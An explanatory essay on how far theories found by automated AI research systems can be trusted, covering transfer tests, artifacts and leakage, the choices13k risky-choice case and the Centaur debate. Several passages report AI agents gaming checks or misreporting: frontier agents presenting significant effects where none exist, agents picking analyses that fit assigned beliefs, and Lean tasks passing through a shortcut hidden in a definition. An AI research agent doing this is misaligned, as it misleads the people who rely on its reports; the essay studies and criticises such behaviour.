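# Trusting scientific theories found by automated AI research systems

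## AI systems that produce theories, and what there is to trust

An AI research system is software, now usually built on language models, that proposes hypotheses or theories and does some or all of the testing. A theory here is a general claim about how something works that yields predictions for cases nobody has observed yet. It can take the form of a sentence, an equation, a computer program or a trained neural network.

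*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) traces the ambition to automate science back to programs of the 1980s that rediscovered physical laws from data, and to Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genetics, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. People had engineered Adam's model of the organism, its assays and its search space in advance. Language models have removed the need for much of that preparation, and *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) already covers more than fifty systems, sorted by the stages of research they automate.

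Checking has not kept pace with what AI systems produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of off-the-shelf agents (language models that use tools and run in a loop) a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had written more than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, which is encouraging, but the rest could still contain some.

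Suppose a greenhouse keeps records on 200 trays of seedlings, listing each tray's number, soil, watering time, and seedling weight after three weeks. The owner gives the spreadsheet to an AI research system and asks what makes seedlings heavy. The system produces the theory that watering later in the day makes seedlings heavier because less of the water evaporates. The theory is plausible but wrong, because the extra weight comes from sunlight. The gardener starts watering at the door and finishes at the window, so the trays watered last also get the most sun.

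### What the systems produce, and what scores them

One way to get a theory out of such records is to fit a neural network to them and then study the network. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) did this for the choices that animals and people make while learning from rewards. Many of their networks had only one to four units. They scored each network by how much probability it gave to the subject's actual choices on trials held out of the fitting. On animal data, the networks beat more than thirty classical models. The researchers then plotted how each reward shifted a network's preference between actions, and inferred a learning strategy from the plot. The score measures how well the network predicts choices, but it does not test whether the researchers inferred the right strategy.

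Other systems search through equations or programs. In symbolic regression, software assembles formulas from variables, operators and constants and keeps the ones that fit. In *LLM-PySR*, the method in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), a language model plans the search (which variables, which operators, how deep a formula), and a conventional program enumerates the formulas and fits their constants. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) uses a language model to write the skeleton of a short program, with blanks for the numbers, and an optimiser to fill them in. Programs are scored by mean squared error on the training data, which is the average of (observed − predicted)² over cases the search has already used. A more general tool, *automodel* (2026), handles anything from compact formulas to the equations inside a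 scientific simulator, and the researcher sets the objectives.

AI systems can also produce theories from published papers. Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, had a language model synthesise about 2,900 theories from 13,700 papers and scored the theories against later papers.

Closed-loop systems automate the most research because they gather their own data. *AUTO-PSYCH* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that studies which sequences of coin flips look random to people. One agent writes a theory in plain words and then turns it into a program that predicts choices. Another proposes 100 to 300 candidate questions, and the system picks those whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. The system puts the experiment online, recruits participants, and collects the answers in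 under an hour. A critic agent looks for data that the best theory predicts badly, and the cycle starts again. The system scores each theory on how well it predicts each answer after fitting to the others, minus a small penalty for every line of code. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a similar loop, followed by a preregistered study with new participants.

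A closed-loop system could help the greenhouse owner by reversing the order of watering and observing the result, but only if it tried that experiment. A system that picks experiments where its candidate theories disagree has no particular reason to vary something that none of them mentions. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, make the related point that a search cannot find anything that its language for describing experiments leaves out.

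### Four claims that trust may concern

Trusting a theory can mean accepting any of at least four claims: that the theory fits the data it was built from, that it predicts new data of the same kind, that it predicts data gathered differently, and that its stated mechanism is the real one. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before.

Fit is cheap. A formula with 200 adjustable constants can reproduce the weights of 200 trays exactly and be useless for the next tray.

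To test whether a theory predicts more data of the same kind, the owner sets aside fifty trays before the search starts and uses these held-out data only to score the result. If the system sees the score, revises its theory and tries again, the fifty trays have become part of the search. Even if the owner prevents this, the watering theory still passes, because the fifty trays stood in the same greenhouse and the same gardener watered them in the same order.

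It fails in a second greenhouse, where another gardener starts at the window. There the late trays are the dark ones, and the theory predicts the wrong way round. Scoring a theory on a dataset that somebody gathered separately is a transfer test. (An out-of-distribution test is a relative of it: the tester scores the theory on data that differ in a known way from the data used in the search, such as trays grown in winter.)

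Suppose the system learns from this and proposes that sunlight makes seedlings heavy. That theory predicts well in both greenhouses and in a dozen more, but it may still have the mechanism wrong. Sunny shelves are also warm, and perhaps the warmth makes the seedlings heavy. Testing the theory in more sunlit greenhouses will not settle this, but growing seedlings under a lamp that gives light without heat might.

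The gap between prediction and mechanism has appeared in experiments. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not been trained on. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on each planet, and used symbolic regression to find a law that fit its answers. The law looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed depending on which part of the data they used.

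This failure may partly reflect the particular network rather than prediction in general. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute it to design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated labels, so it had to learn in training which positions were close together. With continuous coordinates, and some noise added in training, a network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When the researchers also restricted it to the most recent positions, it came to represent forces, as Newton did. So a network trained to predict can learn the mechanism. But ellipses and forces both predict orbits well, and Liu and colleagues could tell them apart because they already knew the right answer, which someone with a new theory of an unfamiliar subject does not.

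*AUTO-PSYCH* had the same difficulty with real people. Prystawski and colleagues ran the whole loop three times from the same starting theories. Two runs ended with theories in which people compare a sequence with a mental prototype of randomness. The other ended with a theory in which people judge, roughly by Bayesian inference, whether a fair coin produced the sequence, with a penalty for sequences that look too balanced. Despite these differences, the typical gap between the predictions of any two of the final theories was at most 0.092 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. Jagadish and colleagues call this the problem of identifiability. They suggest brain recordings as an extra constraint, since two programs that predict the same choices may imply different computations in the brain.

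How much of this matters depends on what the theory is for. The owner can use the watering rule to forecast next month's weights in the same greenhouse, even though the rule is false. But watering every tray at dusk won't make the seedlings heavier.

### Artifacts, leakage and luck

The watering theory is based on a dataset artifact, a regularity that comes from how somebody gathered or processed the data rather than from the thing under study. An artifact that lets a model or method score well without solving the intended problem is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. The researchers trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way. When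 the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions.

Medical data contain less obvious versions. Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, tested models that screen for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough. They report ROC-AUC, the chance that a model rates a random person with the disease higher than a random person without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The models reached up to 0.76 when trained and tested on the same collection of recordings, but often fell below 0.6 on other collections. One collection spanned several countries with different recording devices and tuberculosis rates. In that collection, one model's average rating of people *without* the disease followed their country's tuberculosis rate almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). The model had apparently learned to recognise where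 a recording came from.

Leakage is a different fault, in which information from the test data reaches the system before scoring. If the gardener weighed some trays twice and entered them under two numbers, one copy may end up in the search data and the other among the held-out trays. The system can then score well on those trays by reproducing weights it was given instead of predicting them. With language models, leakage can also occur because a published result may already be in the training text. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, therefore disguised the data from three published economics studies before giving them to agents. They renamed the variables and changed the study years, and when they later searched the logs of 24,542 sessions, they found no mention of the studies.

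A single dataset can have both leakage and artifacts, and fixing one may do little to fix the other. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. In a naive split, 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training data, which is leakage. The real articles also all come from one newswire and the fake ones from other outlets, so a model can tell them apart by house style, which is an artifact. Verma removed the duplicates, the newswire's name, and a topic label that perfectly separated real from fake articles on its own. The F1 score (where 1 is perfect) fell only slightly, from 0.9935 to 0.9814. On a separately built collection of political claims, models trained on the cleaned articles ranked true and false statements little better than chance.

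A theory can also score well by luck. Reporting the best of many attempts inflates the score, which is called a selection effect. Suppose the greenhouse system had tried tray numbers too, and found that even-numbered trays were heavier. No cause connects the two, but among enough useless rules a few will fit. If each useless rule has a 5% chance of passing a significance test, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* rules passes is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 64% for 20 rules and more than 99% for 100.

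Current agents readily report statistically significant effects where none exist. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, and set the programme's true effect on every outcome to zero. They asked agents for a compelling, defensible finding. Four frontier agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, whereas an analysis fixed in advance would do so about 5% of the time. The prompt invited agents to search for a result, but people do make requests like it.

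The finished report also doesn't reveal the search behind it. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposite prior beliefs about a question, then had each agent fit 100 analyses to the same data and choose one to report. The agents tended to reach conclusions that matched the beliefs they were given. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the reports. Panels of human experts checked a sample of 40, and most of the experts on the panel agreed in 78% of cases. Even if the reported analysis is defensible, the problem is that the reader never sees the other 99.

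Artifacts and selection effects look the same in the original data, because both give a bad theory a good score, but new data can distinguish them. If next month's trays are weighed in the same greenhouse, the even-number rule will predict no better than chance, because it fit the first trays by luck. The watering theory will predict as well as before, because the gardener still walks from the door to the window. An artifact lasts until the data are gathered in a different way. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks. A rule that only overfits its training data fails on new data from the same source, while a shortcut passes that test and fails on data that differ systematically.

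So a large held-out set is good evidence against luck but almost no evidence against an artifact. Ten thousand more trays from the same greenhouse would make the watering theory look better established. Using a more capable system doesn't solve this problem either. When Verma replaced the simple word-counting model with a small pretrained language model, the score within the collection rose to 0.9993, but the loss on unfamiliar topics more than doubled. It is also easy to mistake luck for an artifact. A theory that fails in the second greenhouse may have been either, and finding out which requires testing it on fresh trays from the first greenhouse.

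### Why proofs are different

Mathematics can avoid most of these problems because a computer can check a proof. In a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, the author writes the proof as code and the computer checks that every step follows by the rules of logic. Readers don't need to know how many attempts failed first, or to trust whatever wrote the proof. Gusev and Bernal Neira write that in September 2026 about ten thousand OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. By their account, the proof took 88 hours, and putting it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

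The checker cannot establish whether the formal statement matches the claim its author meant. In one research swarm, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed the checker by using a shortcut hidden in a definition. In another project, human reviewers caught a theorem that held only trivially, because the only object it covered was the zero function. Somebody still has to compare the statement with the intended claim, though that usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

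Empirical theories have no equivalent of a proof checker. Lean can check proofs because mathematicians have written down the rules of inference in full, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how seedlings grow. Confidence in an empirical theory has to come from several imperfect checks, each meant to catch a different kind of error.

### The order of the checks

The checks are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Transfer tests can use existing datasets, while attempts at refutation take other people's time.

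| Check | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Transfer to other datasets | Does the theory still predict when somebody else gathered the data in another way? |
| Audit of the search | How many attempts lie behind the reported score, and how did the system choose among them? |
| Known-answer test, on simulated data whose true rule the tester knows | Does the system recover the rule when there is one, and report nothing when there is none? |
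| Preregistration, a dated record of predictions and analysis plan that nobody can edit later | Did the predictions exist before anyone had collected or seen the data? |
| Attempts at refutation by rivals and outsiders | Does the theory survive people who have a reason to look for its failures? |

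## Testing the theory on other datasets

Psychologists ran a transfer test on a theory of how people choose between gambles, which a machine search had found using the largest dataset of such choices. The numbers they published show where the theory went wrong and roughly why.

### The search for a theory of choice

In an experiment on risky choice, a person picks one of two gambles. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of choosing between an even chance of winning or losing $100 and a certain $0. The two are worth the same on average, but most people prefer the certain $0. A theory of risky choice takes the payoffs and probabilities of two gambles, A and B, and predicts what share of people will choose A.

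Influential papers had relied on a few dozen such problems, and the largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300. Bourgin and colleagues presented choices13k, a dataset with more than 13,000 problems and 240,000 judgments. The answers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Thomas, Straub and colleagues, who later reanalysed the data, describe the conditions in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024). All 14,711 participants came from the United States. Each made ten choices on each of 20 problems and received $0.75 plus a bonus that depended on one randomly chosen trial. The researchers admitted only people with a good record on the site and dropped anyone who had picked the same side more than 80% of the time, a filter that does not catch people who click at random.

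In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used 9,831 of the problems to search for a theory. An unconstrained neural network might predict well but would explain little, so they built networks that could express only theories of a given form, then loosened that restriction step by step.

The simplest form is expected value, V = Σ *xᵢpᵢ*, which weights each payoff *xᵢ* by its probability *pᵢ*. Expected utility replaces each payoff with its worth to the person, V = Σ *u*(*xᵢ*)*pᵢ*, and the network learns the curve *u* from the data. Prospect theory also transforms the probabilities with a curve π, V = Σ *u*(*xᵢ*)π(*pᵢ*), and the network learns both curves. The chance of choosing a gamble then rises with exp(ηV), where η measures how consistently people follow their own valuations. Peterson and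 colleagues also let a network combine one gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, and finally gave it both gambles as input, so that the value of one could depend on the other.

Each network was trained on about 9,000 problems and tested on about 1,000 others. One measure is the share of problems on which the model and most people favour the same gamble.

| Form of the theory | Agreement with the majority |
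|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.33% |
| Any function of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

To build the "mixture of theories" they proposed, they looked for the problems on which the unconstrained network outperformed the classic forms by the most. In many of these, one gamble *dominates* the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, option A dominates option B. Option A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and option B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities 0.1, 0.05 and 0.85.

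The mixture model has two utility curves and two probability curves, and small networks set each curve's weight based on the two gambles. When one gamble dominates the other, the model instead uses a single choice rate learned from the data. It predicted about as well as the unconstrained network, and people can interpret its parts. Peterson and colleagues tried 21 other published theories, and none beat prospect theory on this dataset. They also replicated their main findings on 1,000 further problems with new participants.

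The review *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* described the result as the discovery of a new theory and predicted that it would drive later studies of risky choice. Thomas and colleagues quote a commentary suggesting that researchers could leave generating theories to machine learning. Peterson and colleagues were more careful, and wrote that turning their description of people's choices into an account of the process behind those choices would still take human ingenuity.

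### The same kind of network on laboratory data

Thomas and colleagues used two datasets from public competitions in predicting choices, CPC15 and CPC18. Both came from laboratory experiments with students at two Israeli universities. CPC15 covers 150 problems and 446 participants. Each student made 750 decisions and received a show-up fee plus the payoff from one randomly chosen trial, about 45 shekels on average. CPC18 adds new problems, tested with the same set-up at the same universities.

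They trained several kinds of model on the laboratory data and on choices13k, and scored each on all three datasets. One was BEAST, a theory written by psychologists in which simulated people combine a gamble's average payoff with a few imagined outcomes. Another was a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, with extra inputs from psychological theory. The rest were mostly neural networks. CPC15 is too small to train a network from scratch, so they first trained one to reproduce BEAST's predictions on invented problems, then adjusted it to fit the real choices.

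The table gives mean squared error on test problems, multiplied by 100. The errors are differences between predicted and observed shares of people.

| Model | Trained on | CPC15 | CPC18 | choices13k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | CPC15 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Same network plus decision noise | CPC15, noise fitted to choices13k | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.53 |
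| Random forest | choices13k | 1.44 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network | choices13k | 2.01 | 2.24 | 1.33 |

The laboratory network had an error of 0.53 on its own dataset, which means it typically missed the observed share by about 7 percentage points. On CPC18, which had new problems and new students in the same laboratories, the error barely rose. On choices13k, which was collected online, the error was five times as large, a typical miss of about 17 points. So the network could handle new gambles and new people, but it predicted poorly when the ​experiment moved online.

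In the other direction, Peterson and colleagues' unconstrained network, trained on choices13k, had a typical error of 11.5 points on that dataset and about 14 on CPC15. A network trained on CPC15 had a typical error of only 7 points there. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause, because the networks trained on choices13k did nearly as well on its test problems as on its training problems. If people behaved the same way in both datasets, we would expect a model trained on the far larger one to predict the smaller one well.

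The difference between CPC15 and choices13k was clearest for dominated gambles. In CPC15, the share of people choosing the better gamble was between 0.84 and 1.00 for 95% of such problems. In choices13k, the range was 0.62 to 0.97. A network trained on choices13k learned this pattern and made no extreme predictions.

The two datasets share few problems, so Thomas and colleagues could not compare people's answers directly. Instead, they compared the two networks' predictions and looked for properties of a gamble that correlated with disagreement between them. In a linear regression, the raw payoffs and probabilities explained 12% of the variance in disagreement. Adding quantities that psychologists and economists had already defined, such as the difference in average payoff and whether one gamble dominates, raised this to 58%. They also tried a popular automatic method for explaining networks,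 which assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction, but found no straightforward way to extract these properties from it, so the analysis relied on researchers already knowing about properties such as dominance.

In every case, the online choices lay closer to 50–50 than the laboratory choices. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants had answered more randomly, and tested this by making the laboratory network noisier. In their model, some people guess. For the rest, the model moves the laboratory network's predictions toward 50–50 by multiplying their log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a factor below 1. The best fit to choices13k had 27.6% of people guessing and a factor of 0.62. With these two adjustments, the laboratory network's error on choices13k fell from 2.77 to 1.53, which closed more than half of the gap to the networks trained on choices13k. Its error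 on CPC15 rose from 0.53 to 1.43, as one would expect if the students had answered less randomly.

This is good evidence for noise but doesn't settle the matter. Thomas and colleagues fitted the two numbers to choices13k, so some improvement was expected, though two numbers can fit little of the chance variation across thousands of problems. Nobody directly observed participants guessing. The online participants also got fewer rounds of feedback and played for less money, and either difference could make people choose less decisively without guessing. Laboratory data aren't necessarily better, either. Thomas and colleagues cite one study in which Mechanical Turk workers did better on an attention check than laboratory participants.

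They also did not run the mixture of theories through the transfer test, and left open whether more constrained models would transfer better. The case against the mixture of theories is indirect. The model matched the unconstrained network on choices13k, and its fixed rate for dominated gambles came from the choices that look different in the laboratory.

Researchers still use choices13k to rank theories. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports an automated search over equations that rediscovered expected utility and prospect theory from 8,931 choices13k problems. The rediscovered prospect theory matched the majority choice on 82.4% of the problems, against 82.33% for Peterson and colleagues' neural version. That difference of about six problems seems too small to show which equation would better predict students' choices in a laboratory.

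### How guessing passes for a weak preference

*Illustration, with invented numbers.* Suppose that a share λ of all answers is random. If the true rate of choosing gamble A is *p*, the rate in the data is

(1 − λ)*p* + λ/2,

because random answers split evenly between A and B. At λ = 0.3, a true rate of 0.95 becomes 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.15 = 0.815.

A model with no term for guessing must fit 0.815 some other way. In the classic theories above, the log-odds of choosing A equal η times the difference in value between the gambles, so low log-odds mean a weak preference.

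| True rate | Rate in the data | True log-odds | Log-odds in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.570 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.710 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.815 | 2.94 | 1.48 |
| 1.00 | 0.850 | no limit | 1.73 |

Guessing shrinks the slight preference in the first row by about 30% and the strong one in the third row by half. If it shrank every preference by the same proportion, a smaller η would account for it and the rest of the theory would come out right, but expected utility with a single η can't reproduce this uneven pattern well. A network that takes both gambles as input can, by learning that a good gamble is less appealing when the other is plainly worse. This looks like a discovery that gambles change each other's value in people's minds. Fitting this pattern may have given the unconstrained network some of its advantage on choices13k, though Thomas and colleagues did not estimate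 how much.

Responses to held-out problems from the same dataset contain the same guessing. If attentive people choose A 95% of the time on a problem, a model that has learned to include the guessing predicts the observed rate of 0.815 exactly. The correct theory of attentive people predicts 0.95, so its squared error is 0.135² ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 in the units of the earlier table. The wrong theory therefore scores better on the test set.

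The same worry applies to Peterson and colleagues' second dataset. It used new problems and new participants, but the participants came from Prolific, another website that recruits people for paid online studies. If a similar share of them guessed, the same flattened preferences would reappear and the replication would succeed.

Someone who knows λ can correct for guessing by solving the formula for *p*. Dominated gambles can be used to estimate λ. If attentive people never choose the worse gamble, then a rate of 0.85 for the better one implies λ = 0.3. This is a strong assumption, since attentive people do sometimes misread a problem. Average rates also can't show whether three people in ten guessed throughout, everyone guessed three times in ten, or nobody guessed and people just cared less. Individual answers would help, because a person who guesses throughout will choose the worse gamble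 about half the time even when the better one is obvious. Thomas and colleagues had only averages, and recommend collecting individual choices.

### Designing the test

The tester should fix the whole theory, including its constants, before scoring it on the new data. Refitting the constants to the new data can be informative, but the resulting score measures how well the theory's form fits that data, not how well the original theory predicts it, so it should go in a separate column.

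The next decision is what should differ between the old data and the new.

| What changes | Example for risky choice | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Gambles with larger payoffs, more outcomes or more dominated pairs | The theory holds only for the range of questions in the search |
| People | Students or retired people instead of online workers | The theory describes one population |
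| Instrument | Different wording, feedback, payment or layout | The format of the task produced the regularity |
| Laboratory | Another team recruits, runs the study and cleans the data | Some habit of the first team, perhaps never written down, produced it |

Ideally these change one at a time. Nearly all of them changed between CPC15 and choices13k, so the transfer error alone wasn't enough to tell whether pay, feedback, population or attention was responsible. CPC18 helped because it changed only the items and the individual students. It also helps to reuse some items unchanged. With a hundred shared problems, Thomas and colleagues could have compared people's answers directly instead of through two networks.

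The transferred theory then needs to be compared with a rival, and for risky choice BEAST is an obvious candidate. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky et al., 2019) compares BEAST with two versions of prospect theory and two other classic models on 48 problems held out from CPC18. The paper recommends starting from a good descriptive theory whenever data are limited.

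The test dataset has to be as new to the baseline as it is to the theory. On CPC15, BEAST has an error of 0.98, compared with 2.01 for the unconstrained network from choices13k. On choices13k, the network has the lower error, 1.33 compared with 2.53 for BEAST. Each model does better on the dataset it came from, and BEAST's designers had tuned it on CPC15's training problems. A fairer comparison would fit an older theory to the same data as the new one, then score both on data not used to develop either.

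This rule is easy to break by accident. Of the two networks in the table trained on choices13k, the one pretrained on BEAST's answers transferred much better to CPC15 (1.38 against 2.01). But BEAST had been tuned to CPC15, so its answers had already given that network some information about how the laboratory students choose. The better transfer is therefore not clear evidence that knowledge of psychology helps a network to generalise, although it may.

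Raw errors from two datasets are also hard to compare because the amount of unavoidable error can differ. The noise ceiling is the best score that any theory could reach given the randomness in the data. Suppose 80% of people would choose A, and the experimenter asks *n* of them once each. The observed share then varies around 0.8 with variance 0.8 × 0.2/*n*. With 20 people, roughly the number per problem in choices13k, even a perfect theory has an expected squared error of 0.008, or 0.8 in the table's units. With 140 people, about the number in CPC15, it is 0.1. (Participants answered each problem several times, which lowers both figures.) An error of 1.0 could therefore be close to perfect in choices13k but mediocre in CPC15.

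One way to estimate the ceiling, the best score a theory could be expected to reach on a dataset, is to split the participants in half and measure how well one half's average predicts the other's. Another is to train a flexible model on the new dataset and use its score as the estimate. Both methods include artifacts in what a theory is expected to predict, so a theory that reaches the ceiling on choices13k has also fitted the participants' guessing. A useful report of a transfer test gives the theory's error on the new data, along with the errors of an older theory transferred the same way and a flexible model trained on that data.

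### A false theory or a narrow one

A theory that fails on new data may still hold under certain conditions. Newton's laws fail near the speed of light, but engineers still use them at much lower speeds. However, a theory that never worked can be excused by claiming that it only holds under certain conditions, so the tester needs a way to distinguish it from a theory that is valid within limits.

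Once the tester has ruled out luck with fresh data from the original source, they can refit only the constants that the theory treats as incidental, such as the noise level or the overall scale. Thomas and colleagues did this in their noise test, where adjusting two numbers recovered much of the lost accuracy. This suggests that students and online workers value gambles in fairly similar ways but differ in how reliably they answer. The watering theory would fail this kind of test, because its central effect would have to change sign in the second greenhouse.

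If the refitted theory works, its defender should say where it applies and test that claim on a third dataset. Suppose the claim is that the mixture of theories describes people who answer quickly online for small sums. It should then predict a new online sample well and a laboratory sample badly, and paying online workers more should push their choices towards the laboratory pattern. If the defender has to add conditions after every failure, the theory is probably wrong.

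A narrow theory may still be good enough for some uses. A company forecasting what hurried customers will click on may want the theory to include their guessing, but an economist studying how people value risk does not.

Sometimes nobody can find conditions under which a model works. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024), for example, Chekroud and colleagues trained models to predict how individual patients would respond to treatment, using data on about 1,500 patients from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The models predicted well within the trial they were trained on, but no better than chance in the others. The researchers also trained models on several trials combined and tested them on the one left out, reasoning that more varied data would cancel the peculiarities of any single trial. This didn't help. All the trials tested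 the same class of drug for the same illness, so a doctor could easily have taken success in one or two of them as a reason to use the model on new patients.

### Centaur: when the new experiments share the shortcut

A theory can also pass a transfer test only because the new data contain the same shortcut as the old. Some shortcuts in automated alignment research have survived an out-of-distribution test. Researchers have argued at length about this possibility for Centaur, a model that *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presented as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

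Binz and colleagues made Centaur by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 psychological experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions and then, trial by trial, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened. Centaur learned to predict the key presses. Its training data included both choices13k and CPC18, so moving from one to the other would not test whether Centaur transfers to a new dataset.

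Binz and colleagues first tested the model on 10% of the participants in each experiment, whom they had held out, so only the people were new. They then tested it on three experiments outside the collection. One was a familiar learning task with a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships. Another had three slot-machine-like options instead of the two in related experiments from the collection. The last was a set of logic problems modelled on a law school entrance exam. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, the average of −ln(the probability the model assigned to the key the person pressed). Lower is better, and guessing at random between two keys scores 0.69.

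| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur outperformed its competitors in every comparison here, and it did worse than the specialised model in only one of the individual experiments with held-out participants. These transfer tests are impressive by the standards of the choices13k debate. Their weakness is that Centaur always receives the participant's earlier choices. People repeat themselves, alternate or drift towards one key in new experiments as well as old ones. A model that had learned these habits could predict the next key in an experiment it knew nothing about, and changing the cover story would not reveal this.

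To look for such a shortcut, a tester can remove the information a person would need to do the task. If the predictions stay good, they must rest on something else. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur still beat specialised models when they gave it no task at all. They also found that, in other tasks, Centaur did worse than those models when it lacked the choice history.

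In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the input on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted human behaviour best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of keys, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. With only the keys left, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Without instructions, or with the order to answer J, it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not really understand instructions.

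Good predictions after the instructions are removed are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a careful person could work out the task from the rest of the transcript. In one task, for example, the transcript still shows a participant seeing a tree with a given leafiness, rejecting it, and learning how many points it would have earned. The result with only the keys left in the transcript is stronger evidence. The order to press J tests the claim that Centaur can simulate any experiment expressible in words, because a human participant given that order would presumably press J. But Liu and Ding also found that Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using at least some of the text's content.

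Binz and colleagues had not answered questions from Live Science about this study by the time the outlet published its story. Part of an answer has come from other researchers. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in the same manner, and then removed parts of the input to eight of them across 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

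R = (ln *k* − score with altered input) / (ln *k* − score with full input),

where *k* is the number of possible answers and ln *k* is the score for guessing. R is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than chance.

| Input | R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Content of what people saw and were told about outcomes replaced by placeholders | −0.12 |
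| Choice history only | −0.26 |

So instructions matter little, as Liu and Ding found, but the details of each trial matter a great deal. Choice history alone accounted for the predictions on the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average across the 27 experiments. A small set of tasks, chosen because Centaur did best on them, had made the shortcut look more general than it is.

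Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in a task where people pick the odd one out of three objects and each trial is independent of the last, but it did change them in a task where each offer depends on the previous answer. If the models had merely followed streaks of keys, the shuffle should have changed their predictions in both tasks.

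Their removal test also has a weakness. The models had not been trained on transcripts full of placeholders, so some of the drop in performance may come from unfamiliar input. Scores below chance mean that the models made confident wrong predictions, which missing information alone would not explain. Measuring how much the choice history can predict by itself would require training a model only on choice histories.

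Other critics doubt that Centaur explains anything even where it predicts well. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's learning tasks, without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Musslick and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur predicts the next choice well but does not behave like a person when it has to produce a whole sequence of choices. Binz and colleagues had found human-like behaviour when they ran such simulations in three types of experiment, so the result may depend on the task. Musslick and colleagues also found that a specialised model beat Centaur on a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data.

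In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, and report that it behaved wildly implausibly when they made simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a human's. A model can predict which key people press and still get memory and reaction times wrong if its training never depended on them.

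Oh and Gobet propose using these models, which they do not regard as theories, to estimate noise ceilings. If such a model predicts people's choices in an experiment much better than the best theory does, the theory has something left to explain. They would restrict this use to the kinds of experiment in Psych-101, because of their results when they tested the models elsewhere.

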